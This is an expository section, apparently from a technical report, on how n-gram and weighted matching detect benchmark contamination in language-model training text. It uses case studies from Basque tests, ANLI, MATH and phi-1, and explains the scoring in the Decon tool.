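Suppose a benchmark author takes a 150-word passage from a newspaper article whose first 60 words come from a news agency. The training text contains another newspaper's article with the same 60 words and a different ending. Forty-eight of the passage's 138 13-grams match, so its coverage is 35%. The any-match rule flags the item, although neither newspaper copied the other and the crawler never visited the first newspaper's website.

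News agencies also rewrite each other's reports, often in another language. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages, using a program to compare the meanings of sentences published on the same day. The paper reports reuse in 52% of the Slovenian agency's articles. However, only 387 articles (37%) still had a match after the researchers removed matches in which the foreign report arrived too late to be the source, so the 52% probably includes these discarded matches.

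Even 37% may be too high, because the program could not reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a different sentence on the same subject. Only 4.4% of the reuse matched one sentence to one other sentence, and the rest split or merged sentences. An n-gram search would miss most of that split or merged text and all of the translated text.

### Wikipedia sentences and names of laws in Basque tests

Latxa is a family of language models for Basque, built in 2024 on Meta's Llama 2. Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) compared the models' 4.2-billion-token Basque training text with 12 tests. They removed very common words and looked for the longest string each item shared with the training text. They then reported the proportion of items with a match at each of several lengths, leaving out items too short to contain a match of that length.

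One of the tests was a Basque version of QNLI, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. With common words removed, 97.1% of its items shared a 3-word string with the training text, 71.0% a 5-word string and 16.4% a 10-word string. Only 1.3% of the items in XStoryCloze, a test of translated short stories, shared a 5-word string, although its items are slightly longer on average. The training text included the Basque Wikipedia, which probably explains the difference.

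Etxaniz and colleagues did not count the QNLI items as contaminated, because they did not find the questions and answers next to the Wikipedia text. The test has 238 items, but probably only about 60 were long enough for the 10-word search, so the 16.4% is around ten items.

EusExams, a set of 16,774 practice questions for public-service examinations, had matches for another reason. Its questions contain the names of laws, government plans and offices, which also appear on public websites. Of the items that were long enough, 13.6% shared a 6-word string with the training text, 7.1% a 9-word string and 0.1% a 15-word string. A law's title can be long enough to match by itself. For example, the English title of one Spanish statute, "Law 39/2015 of 1 October on the Common Administrative Procedure of Public Administrations", has 13 words.

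Etxaniz and colleagues read some of the matches and found no answers alongside the exam questions. They do not say how many they read, and their check does not rule out questions that leaked without answers.

They also do not discuss a third group of matches, which comes from a test of sorting short news texts by topic. Of the items that were long enough, 2.8% shared a 19-word string with the training text. The median item has only 25 words after common words are removed, so such a match covers most of a typical item. The training text included 33 news websites, which may have published the same articles. If they did so without the topic labels, the matches would be overlap with a source rather than leakage.

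### Matches in BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* covers more benchmarks and uses a fixed window. It searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four web collections for 13-grams from 303,139 items in 12 benchmarks. Each item included its passage, question and answer options, but no label marking the correct option. The table shows the percentage of items with at least one match.

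| Benchmark | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | C4 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3.07% | 11.25% | 3.14% | 5.35% |
| SciQ | 0.64% | 4.91% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| MMLU | 0.64% | 1.39% | 0.37% | 0.58% |
| Highest of the other nine | 0.12% | 0.29% | 0.12% | 0.06% |

BoolQ pairs each yes-or-no question with a Wikipedia passage, and SciQ contains science questions with supporting passages. Both had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, whose compilers selected web pages for their educational value. That selection favours pages that resemble or copy encyclopedia articles.

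These percentages would be higher for the full collections. The version of DCLM used has 630 million documents, and the sample included at most one in 630 of them. When the researchers later flagged items to rescore their models, apparently using the whole collection, they found DCLM matches for 65 of the 1,000 SciQ test questions, or 6.5%, which is ten times the share in the sample. For HellaSwag, one of the nine other benchmarks, they found 80 matches among 10,042 items, or 0.8%. The rates for those nine are therefore low partly because the first search covered so little text.

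The paper's appendix attributes the matches to passages rather than leaked answers, but its main text leaves open the possibility that overlap raised the SciQ and MMLU scores. The main text seems safer to rely on, because the search did not check for correct answers and the paper does not describe anyone reading the matched pages.

### Premises and hypotheses in ANLI and MNLI

Searching the training text separately for an item's source passage and for the text written for the test makes it easier to tell a shared source from a leaked item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this with natural language inference tests, in which a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the first two rounds of ANLI, the premises come from Wikipedia, and annotators wrote the hypotheses to fool strong models. MNLI is an older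 test of the same kind.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open language model, for two evenly spaced 13-grams from each premise and each hypothesis. For texts of up to 50 words, they also searched for the whole text. Short sentences such as "The man is asleep" appear in any large collection, so they counted a text as found only if it had at least 13 words.

| Test | Premises found | Hypotheses of 13 words or more found |
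|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 72% | 10 of 273 (3.7%) |
| ANLI, round 2 | 71% | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34% | 3 of 228 (1.3%) |
| MNLI | 21% | 18 of 448 (4.0%) |

If the training text had contained the ANLI files, the search should have found nearly all the long hypotheses too. It found few, which is good evidence that most of the premises in the training text came from Wikipedia or its copies. Some of the hypotheses it did find may also have matched without a leak, for example if an annotator repeated a long phrase from the premise.

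The search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies, and it checked only two places in most premises, so the true share of familiar premises could be higher. It covered OLMo 2's training text, but the models Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested included OLMo 3, whose training text had no search index yet.

### Guessing a masked word

Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders look for signs of leakage in a model's behaviour. In one method, they hide a word in a test item and ask the model to supply it. If the model often succeeds, they suspect that it has seen the item.

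As an invented example, suppose a benchmark copies this premise from Wikipedia: "The lighthouse became automatic in 1987, and its last keeper moved to Dover." The evaluator hides "Dover" and asks a model to fill it in. A model trained on the benchmark might remember the word, but so might one that had read only the Wikipedia article. If the hypothesis is "The keeper left for Dover after 1980", any model can copy the word from the hypothesis. The model can supply "Dover" in all three cases, but only the first is leakage.

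Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, to measure the effect of copying. In the tests made of sentence pairs, the model supplied the hidden word in 43–70% of items when that word could also appear in the other half of the item. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%.

The model may still have memorized the source despite this change. In the stricter version, Qwen3.8-27B recovered 34.0% of the words in the first round of ANLI and 29.0% in MNLI, so ANLI's Wikipedia premises gave it little or no advantage. Better evidence of source familiarity comes from Min-K%++, a related method that measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely tokens in an item. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

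With this method, OLMo 3 32B scored −1.07 and −1.03 on the first two rounds of ANLI, and between −1.49 and −2.25 on the other tests. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such difference. An evaluator without access to OLMo's training text might conclude from OLMo's scores that ANLI had leaked. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the scores to the Wikipedia passages, and their n-gram counts support this.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by hiding words only in text written for the benchmark, such as the hypothesis or the question. A model trained on the article but not the benchmark will not have had that wording in its training data.

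### When the copied text is the answer

In a translation test, the source passage may itself be the answer. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, searched the Pile for documents from the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) competitions. Their index stores a short code for each successive 50-character piece of the Pile. They checked every 50-character string in a test document against this index and joined neighbouring matches into chains. A single match has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, but the chance that all six matches in a chain of six are false is about 10⁻¹⁸.

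The Pile contains a complete document from the 2020 English–Inuktitut test. The document's label suggests that it came from *Nunatsiaq News*, a newspaper in northern Canada, where the Inuit language Inuktitut is spoken. The longest chain was about 300 characters.

Marone and Van Durme searched the Pile only for the non-English side of the tests, so the matching text was the Inuktitut translation, which is the reference answer when a model translates from English. It is unknown whether the Pile also contained the English source text. The flagged WMT16 items in the GPT-3 audit also matched in only one language, but the Inuktitut matches are known to be in the language the model has to produce.

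The article may have reached the Pile from the newspaper's website, without anyone posting the test file. A model that had memorised the article could still reproduce the reference translation when given the English text, though Marone and Van Durme do not show that any model did this. Their index cannot show the text around a match, so it cannot distinguish the newspaper's page from a copy of the test.

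XSum, a test of summarising BBC articles, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its reference summaries are text from the articles, so a crawler that saves an article also saves the answer. Marone and Van Durme measured the longest chains they found as a share of the length they would expect if the Pile contained every summary in full. The share was 40.12% for XSum and about 4% for a test based on Reddit posts.

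Ordinary news text does not produce such chains by chance. The researchers also searched for paragraphs from *New York Times* articles published in August 2023, after the Pile was compiled, and found only isolated matches, including a 50-character string with the name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

### Whether a familiar passage helps

A model gains little obvious advantage from having already read a passage that the test supplies. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* notes that a copy of a BoolQ passage cannot contain the yes-or-no label. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with SQuAD passages suggested that there may still be some benefit.

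Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether larger models benefit from having seen an item's premise in training. They removed or shuffled words in ANLI and MNLI items and checked whether accuracy fell less when the premise was in OLMo's training text. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, in both directions, and about four would be expected by chance. On average, models did 0.8 points worse on items with familiar premises. This suggests that having seen the premise does not help a model handle text with missing or shuffled words, but the test did not measure the effect on intact items.

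A more direct test is to train again without the overlapping documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* did this with DCLM and 1.34-billion-parameter models. Removing the overlapping documents changed average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 58.26% to 58.77% when the training documents were selected at random, and from 62.39% to 62.17% when they were chosen for their similarity to the benchmarks. Both changes are within normal variation between runs.

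However, the average is an insensitive measure. Even if overlap had given a model the answers to all 65 flagged SciQ questions, the seven-test average would have risen by less than 1 point. The seven tests also did not include BoolQ or MMLU.

Having seen the source in training should matter more when the model has to answer from memory, as in MMLU. An encyclopedia article can contain the tested fact, and a knowledge test is supposed to reward learning it. But if the question is a truncated sentence from the article, a correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model can complete the sentence by recalling its wording, as with a proverb.

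BioASQ, a test of biomedical questions with supporting excerpts, shows how much models can answer without the supplied text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five models 1,519 yes-or-no questions with and without the excerpts. They measured the share of above-chance performance that remained:

(score without excerpts − chance) ÷ (score with excerpts − chance).

If guessing scores 0.50, a model that scores 0.90 with the excerpts and 0.82 without them keeps 80% of its margin over guessing (0.32 ÷ 0.40). The five models kept between 64% and 89%. Clues in the wording of the questions probably do not explain this, because on recent test sets a simple program that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer.

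Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split 1,668 questions with short factual answers into two groups by whether most of a question's excerpts had a 13-gram match in OLMo 2's training text. Removing the excerpts lowered performance by about the same amount in both groups, so the models seem to have used general biomedical knowledge rather than memory of the particular excerpts. A medical finding may appear in many papers, so a model can learn it without reading the exact passage that the test uses. If only one article reports an obscure fact, having a copy of that article in the training text could make more difference.

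## Reading the matches by hand in mathematics, code and commonsense tests

With a reading test, an evaluator can search for the passage and the question separately. Most tests of mathematics, programming and common sense have no passage, so every match falls in the question or its answer. The evaluator then has to read the match to judge whether the question leaked or whether people who write such questions use the same phrases.

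### A procedure for reading matches

Published inspections vary, but a sound one would follow these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the matches, or take all of them if there are only a few.
2. Print each match beside the benchmark item, with enough of the training document around it to show any answer.
3. Ask whether the document poses the same question. One test is whether a correct answer to one would also be a correct answer to the other.
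4. If the question is the same, look for an answer and check that it is right.
5. Record the match as a shared phrase, a shared source passage, a question alone or a question with its answer.

The question comes before the answer because, as Xu and colleagues explain, a question usually contains enough detail to identify the item, while an answer may be a single number. Finding "18" on a page isn't evidence of a leak unless the page also has the question.

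An evaluator who wants to know what share of the flagged items leaked should sample items rather than matches, then read every document that matches each sampled item. A problem that 50 websites have copied produces 50 matches, so it can dominate a sample of matches.

### Four matches in phi-1's exercises

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python programs. The last stage of its training, on about 880,000 short exercises written by GPT-3.5, raised its score on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, from 29% to 50.6%. Such a jump could be a sign of leakage, so the researchers compared the exercises with the test. They found four HumanEval problems that shared a 13-gram with an exercise and judged all four to be false positives.

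They print one of the four pairs. The HumanEval task is to find the largest integer in a list of positive integers that occurs at least as many times as its own value. The exercise is to sum the squares of the frequencies. Both define "the frequency of an integer" as "the number of times it appears in the list" in the same 15-word sentence, which contains three 13-grams.

For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the answer to the HumanEval problem is 2, and the answer to the exercise is 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. Because the questions are different, there is no need to look for an answer, and the match counts as a shared phrase. The problem as printed has 48 words, which make 36 13-grams. Only 3 of these match, or 8%, so a coverage rule would not have flagged the problem.

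The verdict on this pair is clearly right, but it leaves open whether other exercises pose a HumanEval problem in different words. Gunasekar and colleagues knew this, and they also looked for exercises with similar code. Between 71 and 116 of the 164 problems had a close match, depending on how similar the code had to be. They removed the matching exercises and retrained the model.

With the strictest definition of a close match, they removed about 42,500 exercises. The new model solved 53 of the 71 similar problems, down from 58, and 30 of the other 93, up from 25, so its overall score did not change. With looser definitions, the score fell to between 45% and 46%, but those models also had fewer exercises to learn from, in one case 40% fewer. This experiment gives much better evidence than the four readings do that copied problems did not produce most of phi-1's score.

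It again shows that matched items can be easier. StarCoder, a model from another developer, solved 57.7% of the 71 similar problems and 29.0% of the rest, although it had not trained on these exercises.

### One hundred matches from MATH

In *LLEMMA*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models on a large collection of mathematical text. They then searched the collection for 30-grams from the 5,000 high-school competition problems in the MATH test set and from their official solutions. They found matches for 348 problems (7%) and 34 solutions in the collection's web pages. The paper gives the share of solutions as 0.6%, though 34 of 5,000 is nearer 0.7%.

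The researchers read 100 randomly chosen matches between a problem and a web page. The table groups their results by the kinds of match used here.

| What the web page contained | Matches | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|
| The problem without a solution | 41 | Question alone |
| The problem with a wrong or missing answer | 9 | Question alone |
| The problem with a different solution but the right answer | 49 | Question with its answer |
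| The problem with the official solution | 1 | Question with its answer |
| A different problem | 0 | Shared phrase |

All 100 matches were leaks, but all four of phi-1's were false positives. The longer window probably explains much of the difference, since few stock phrases are 30 words long.

Half of the inspected pages had the right answer, almost always with a solution worded differently from the official one. If the sample is representative of the 348 problems, about 174 of them had their answer on a matching page, five times as many as the search for official solutions suggested.

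Even so, the larger Llemma model does not seem to have gained from the leaked problems. It solved 60 of the 370 problems (16%) with a match in either the problem or the solution, compared with 25% of the whole test. The matched problems were harder, with nearly half at the highest of MATH's five difficulty levels. If the model had done as well on them as on unmatched problems of the same level, it would also have solved about 60. A model that could solve only a quarter of the test may have been too weak to benefit from the leaked problems, so this result can't be assumed to hold for current models.

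### Stock wording in problems

Azerbayev and colleagues repeated the search with 20-grams and got similar results, except that some of the matches were now false positives. They do not say how many, but they give an example. A MATH problem and a web page both begin "A number is selected at random from 1 through 100, inclusive". In MATH, the task is to find the probability that the number is a perfect square, which is 1/10, while on the web page it is to find the probability that the number is a divisor of 50, which is 3/50.

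The two problems share their first 20 words, and the MATH problem has only 22. Eight of its ten 13-grams match, and this 80% coverage is enough to make it dirty under the stricter rules. A coverage rule gives little protection against false positives here, as with a test item that consists only of a proverb. The 30-word window avoids this mistake, but the problem is too short to be detected that way even if it had leaked.

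Notation can match too. In a 10-gram search, an official solution matched a page about computer graphics because both contained the standard rotation matrix. There is essentially one way to write that matrix, and most authors type it with the same code.

Lists of numbers can fill even a 30-word window. One of Llemma's own solutions listed the numbers from 1 to 100 and matched a paper on Moroccan medicinal plants that cited its references 65 to 116 one by one. The two lists share the 36 numbers from 65 to 100.

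Problems also share endings, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction". This one has seven words, too few to cause a match by itself in most searches, but it can lengthen a match on the words before it.

In multiple-choice tests, the answer options can match even when the questions do not. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, show two algebra questions from MMLU, each asking which of two statements are true. The statements differ, but the four options, from "True, True" to "False, True", are the same. Counting each option's letter as a word, the options have 12 words, so they produce three matching 10-grams and no 13-gram. An evaluator can avoid such matches by searching for the question without its options.

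### Programs that do part of the reading

Because reading takes time, newer inspections leave some of it to programs. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) searched training text for items from WinoGrande, a test in which a model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two words. For each of 1,267 items, a program found the longest n-gram that also occurred in the training text and extracted 100 words around each occurrence. OpenAI's o1 model then checked whether any of these extracts contained the whole sentence.

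This finds copies that an exact search would miss, for example when a paper's source file has a line-break code in the middle of the sentence. o1 found 22 of the items (1.7%) in RedPajama, an open collection from 2023, each of them once, in an academic paper. It found none in the Pile.

The method skips any item whose longest n-gram occurs more than 100 times, so it would miss an item that hundreds of sites had copied in full. It also follows only the longest n-gram, so it can miss a copy that matches in shorter pieces. For example, a paper might print an item with a line-break code that leaves matching runs of nine and eight words, while an unrelated page shares ten words with the same item. The program would extract only the unrelated page, and o1 would not receive the paper.

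The inspection was still useful, because the scores alone could have suggested widespread leakage. When Gevers and colleagues reworded the items, every model did worse. Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, fell from 63% to 52%. A drop like that can be a sign that a model remembers the original wording, but the search had found no WinoGrande items in the Pile. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from scoring the reworded items differently.

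Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Prover*, divide the work differently. Their models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and are trained on both Lean theorems and problems in ordinary language. A program removes the name and proof from each theorem and looks for an identical statement in the tests. It confirms a match by itself only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. An ordinary-language problem must match in full and have at least 12 tokens of content.

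The minimum lengths exist because short theorems, like stock phrases, can recur without being copied. For example, the statement that a + b = b + a for natural numbers takes about 14 tokens in Lean, and many people have independently written it the same way.

A person reviews matches on a theorem's name or on text that is only similar. For example, the miniF2F test has a theorem called mathd_numbertheory_185, which comes from a MATH problem about remainders. A training file with that name probably concerns the same problem, but someone has to check that it states the same theorem.

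The program confirmed 29 leaked problems out of 2,137 (1.4%), including 16 of the 244 in miniF2F, and the developers deleted every training example that contained one. The count is a minimum because it excludes the matches set aside for review, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many there were or what the reviewers decided. The confirmed matches made up 0.03% of the training tokens, so the developers could probably have deleted the doubtful ones too without losing much training data.

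### What a sample can rule out

Suppose an inspector reads 100 matches and finds no leak. If a share s of all the matches are leaks, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − s)ⁿ. The largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 100, s is about 3%, so that share of the matches could still be leaks.

The same limit applies to Azerbayev and colleagues' sample. None of the 100 matches they read was a different problem, but up to 3% of all their 30-gram matches could still be false positives. Their other figures are less exact. For example, 41 of the pages had no solution, which implies a true share between 31% and 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues read all four of their matches, so their result has no sampling error.

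The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every leak and reads a random sample of the matches. If the inspector misses a quarter of the leaks, the limit after 100 readings rises from 3% to 4%. If the inspector just reads the first 100 matches in a file, most may come from the same few websites.

### Leaks that the search missed

An inspector reads only the matches that the search found, so reading them cannot reveal a leak that the search missed. Yang and colleagues showed how much such leaks can raise a model's score. They had a language model reword test items, for example changing "lay 16 eggs per day" in a GSM8K question about Janet's ducks to "produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded items 16 times over. Its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU.

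A 10-gram search found none of the reworded MMLU items in the three subjects tested. This was partly by design, because the program that reworded the items tried again if a search could still detect one. People who reword a question for a quiz site aren't trying to avoid detection and probably leave some long phrases intact.

Yang and colleagues also looked for reworded test items in real training data. They used a program to find the training example most similar to each item, and GPT-4 to judge whether it was a rewording. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4 identified rewordings of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%). Phi-1's exercises also came from an OpenAI model, so a 13-gram search whose only four matches were false positives is weak evidence that those exercises contained no HumanEval problems.

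A similar exercise is not necessarily a copy. In Yang and colleagues' CodeAlpaca example, both texts ask for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. This exercise is so common that a model could easily write it without having seen HumanEval.

### Disagreements between readers

Reading a match does not always show whether it is a leak. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that finds exact matches and also strings in which some words have been replaced, added or left out. The researchers compared 2,564 items from seven benchmarks with 1.4 trillion tokens of web text. Exact matching flagged 338 items, and the new program flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and classified 18 as the same question in slightly different words ("semantic contamination"), 11 as the same question with different numbers ("template leakage") and 7 as false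 positives. They conclude that the first two groups, 81% of the additional matches, were real.

They also print every pair, so readers can check the verdicts. Some are hard to defend:

| Benchmark question | Text on the web | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11. Which is the larger? | The same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution | Template leakage |
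| What is 123 / 8? | What is 163/4? | Template leakage |
| Find the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55 | A worked solution that needs the greatest common divisor of 30 and 56 | False positive |
| What factors increase the likelihood of burnout? | An article's heading, "What Factors Increase the Risk of Burnout?" | Semantic contamination |
| A question about the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act | An article that names the act while discussing an ancient skeleton | Semantic contamination |

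If a page about 163/4 counts as a leak of the question about 123/8, then so does any other division exercise. The third pair also differs mainly in its numbers, but it got the opposite verdict. The burnout heading is a question that anyone writing about burnout might ask, and the last match is only the name of a law.

A benchmark item has leaked, as defined here, only if the item itself is in the training text, which excludes all 11 problems with different numbers. In the first pair, for example, the answers are 18 and 79, and a model that learns the method from the web page has learned what the test is meant to measure. Yang and colleagues consider such cases an open question, because a model might memorise the solution without being able to adapt it.

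At least four of the 18 reworded questions also look like cases of shared phrases or sources. That leaves at most 14 apparent leaks among the 36 matches, or 39% instead of 81%. The true number could be higher, because Yoneda and colleagues print only one of the closest texts for each item, and another page might contain the question itself.

Such disagreements matter more when the people classifying the matches have a stake in the result. Developers often inspect the matches for their own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 and Microsoft for phi-1. They have the best access to the training text, but every match they classify as harmless makes their model's score look more trustworthy. In the phi-1 paper, Gunasekar and colleagues printed one of their four pairs, so readers have to trust their judgment on the other three. Developers could print all the pairs they inspect, as Yoneda and colleagues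 did, or have someone outside the company classify the same sample and report how often the two classifications agree.

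## Matching programs that give common phrases less weight

*K2-Horizon* reports 197,149 matches between the training text and 18 benchmarks. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person about 3,300 hours, so a program has to make most of the decisions in a search of this size. Several open projects have programs that make some of the same distinctions as a human inspector, either by giving less weight to wording that many texts share or by scoring an item's question, answer and passage separately.

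### How Decon finds and extends a match

Decon is an open program that the Allen Institute for AI wrote for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3*, it is meant to find text that comes directly from a benchmark item and ignore both chance matches and the item's source material. The developers used it on data for the last stages of training, beginning with a 100-billion-token mix, because earlier studies suggest that models memorise most near the end.

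The program works in five steps:

1. It splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and a passage, if the item has them, and cuts these into n-grams, by default of 5 tokens. An index records which items contain each n-gram.
2. It goes through each training document and looks up n-grams at regular intervals. Most of them are in no benchmark item, so it moves on.
3. When an n-gram is in the index, the program lists every item that contains it. It then moves left and right from that point, looking up each n-gram on the way.
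4. Each listed item gets credit for the n-grams it contains and a miss for those it lacks. After 11 misses the program drops the item from the list. It stops when the list is empty or the document ends.
5. It scores each item by how much of it matched, giving rare n-grams more weight.

Checking only some of the n-grams overlooks few copied passages. If the program looks up every fifth 5-gram, any copied run of nine tokens contains at least one that it checks. Because the program allows some misses, it can keep matching a copy that has been edited. One changed word breaks up to five 5-grams, so an item can stay on the list through two changed words (ten misses), but a third will usually remove it. Matches found before the removal still count.

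When Decon matches a "hot" n-gram, one of the most common in benchmarks (a likely example is "which of the following is"), it moves forward one token at a time until it reaches a rarer match or none at all, rather than extending the match from the hot n-gram. It does this mainly to save time. *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the page for a Python version of Decon, shows a run that checked 5.2 million lines of training text in about three and a half minutes and flagged 1,851 documents.

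### Inverse document frequency

Inverse document frequency, or IDF, is a measure of how rare a word or phrase is. Search engines have long used it to give rare search words more weight than common ones. The usual definition is

idf(x) = log(N ÷ df(x)),

where N is the number of documents in a collection and df(x) is the document frequency of x. In a collection of a billion documents, using logarithms to base 10, an n-gram found in 100,000 documents has a weight of 4, and one found in a single document has a weight of 9.

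Decon's formula for the overlap between an item and a stretch of training text is

O = (sum of idf for the item's n-grams that also occur in the training text) ÷ (sum of idf for all the item's n-grams),

with each distinct n-gram counted once. If every n-gram had the same weight, this would be ordinary coverage.

One invented question, from a proverb test, is "Paraphrase briefly: 'You can lead a horse to water but you cannot make it drink.'" A web page about managing staff quotes the saying, but the question has not leaked. A second invented question, "How many passengers did Orla Venn take from Torvik to Skarsund on 14 May 1893?", has leaked, because a quiz site has copied it and changed the opening to "What number of passengers".

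Each question has 15 words and therefore 11 5-grams, if each word counts as one token. In each, 13 consecutive words match, which gives nine matching 5-grams. Suppose that each 5-gram in the saying occurs in 100,000 of a billion web pages, and that every other 5-gram in the two questions occurs in only one page.

| Method | Proverb question | Ferry question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain overlap | 9 ÷ 11 = 82% | 9 ÷ 11 = 82% |
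| Weighted by frequency on the web | 36 ÷ 54 = 67% | 81 ÷ 99 = 82% |
| Weighted by frequency in benchmarks | 45 ÷ 55 = 82% | 45 ÷ 55 = 82% |

With a threshold of 80%, plain overlap flags both questions. Weighting by web frequency flags only the leaked one, because the nine matches in the saying count for 4 each and the two unmatched n-grams count for 9 each.

### Counting over benchmarks instead of the web

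The last row of the table applies to Decon. *Olmo 3* does not define idf or name the collection, but the program adds up the weights while it builds the benchmark index, before it has read any training text. It must therefore count the benchmark items that contain an n-gram, not the web pages.

Suppose the index holds 100,000 items and only one contains the horse-to-water saying. Each of the saying's 5-grams then has a weight of log(100,000 ÷ 1) = 5, the same as "paraphrase briefly you can lead". The saying looks as rare as Orla Venn's name, although it is common on the web, and the weighted overlap returns to 82%. If 100 items contained the saying, its 5-grams would weigh 3 each and the overlap would be 27 ÷ 37, or 73%.

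This weighting discounts the stock wording of tests, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" or the LSAT opening about "a complete and accurate list". It helps with mathematics and exam questions, but much less with proverbs, quotations and names of laws.

A program can count how often phrases occur in the training text, but it then has to read that text before it can score anything. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication* describes a tool that counts how often each benchmark n-gram occurs in the training set. A later step uses the counts to decide whether to remove the n-gram and split the document. OpenAI's 10-document rule also relied on frequency in the training text, which makes a widely copied question look like a common phrase.

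Decon's formula would avoid that drawback even with web counts, because it divides by the item's own total. If 10,000 sites had copied the ferry question word for word, each of its n-grams would weigh only 5, but an exact copy would still score 55 ÷ 55 = 100%. For the same reason, no weighting can help with an item that consists only of a saying, since it would score 100% against any text that quotes the saying in full.

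For most items, the choice of weights probably matters less than the threshold. In the MAPS conversation about the promotion, the proverb makes up only 13% of the 5-grams, and no plausible weighting would bring that share near the 80% threshold.

### Short questions, answers and passages

Decon is also meant to require a closer match for short questions, which are more likely to match by accident. The formula printed in *Olmo 3* seems to be wrong, because it does the opposite. It leaves the overlap unchanged for questions of up to 20 tokens and multiplies it by 0.8 for those of 50 or more, so an exact copy of a long question would score only 0.8. The setting's name, "perfect_match_decay_start", suggests that the factor is instead the overlap required, which is 100% up to 20 tokens and falls to 80% at 50. If so, this rule alone would clear the proverb question, since its 82% overlap is not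 a perfect match. It would also clear the edited copy of the ferry question, unless a matching answer made up for the difference.

The final score combines the parts of the item:

| Parts of the item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and passage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| Question only | 1.00 | – | – |

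A question with fewer than 20 distinct n-grams passes some of its weight to the other parts. The share it keeps is

0.5 + 0.5 × (number of n-grams ÷ 20).

The invented lighthouse item shows how Decon's scoring treats a shared source. Its question, "Why did the last keeper leave the lighthouse?", has eight words and four 5-grams, so it keeps only 60% of its weight, leaving 0.42. The answer and the passage share the remaining 0.58. A travel site that reprints the whole paragraph, including the reason the keeper left, but not the question, can therefore score at most 0.58. In practice, Decon would not compute this score, because it checks the question first and continues only if enough of the question matches.

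The developers arrived at this design after their first version missed copies of SQuAD because of a preprocessing error. That version also handled DROP badly, since DROP asks short questions about long passages. For multiple-choice tests, they also switched from matching the answer labels A, B, C and D to matching the full text of the answers.

The weights can also make the program miss questions that leak without their answers. If an item has an answer but no passage, a page with an exact copy of the question alone scores at most 0.75. The Python version's settings list a threshold of 0.8, so that page would stay in the training text. *Olmo 3* is inconsistent about such cases, since it describes a strong match on an informative question as sufficient but also requires the answer to appear nearby. In the search by Xu and colleagues, about 30% of dirty items had leaked without their answers,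 so the documented rule could miss a large share of leaks.

Decon's answer check is fairly loose. The example in *Fast contamination detection for ML training data* is a physics question about a silvered lens, with the answer "concave f 10 cm". The matching web text has all 28 words of the question, but the two options after them are "convex f 20 cm" and "concave f 20 cm". Decon compares short answers token by token, so "concave f 20 cm" may count as a near match. The result is still correct because the question did leak.

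### K2-Horizon's stricter settings

The developers of the K2-Horizon models ran a modified Decon on all their training data. Its 8-token windows lower the plain overlap of both the proverb question and the ferry question to 6 of 8, or 75%, well below the 85% needed for removal. *K2-Horizon* confirms that rare n-grams get more weight and that short items need a closer match.

They scanned for 208 benchmarks and looked at the results for each, but removed matches only for the 18 whose scores they report. Copies of the other 190 may still be in the training text. Anyone who tests the models on one of those benchmarks should first search the training data for it, which is feasible because most of that data is public.

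The 197,149 matches were in 88,625 documents, which the developers deleted whole. MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for about 85% of the matches. Roughly 172,000 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were near-exact copies that plain coverage would probably have caught too. No document matched the 2025 AIME problems or GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The number of matches per document also helps distinguish leaks from shared phrasing. For GSM8K, the program found 5,218 matches in 966 documents, an average of more than five per document. A shared phrase might make one word problem match by accident, but five matches at 0.85 in one document suggest a copied test file or exercises made from one. This evidence is weaker for tests whose questions all follow one template, because a single text can then resemble many items.

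### Removing common words before matching

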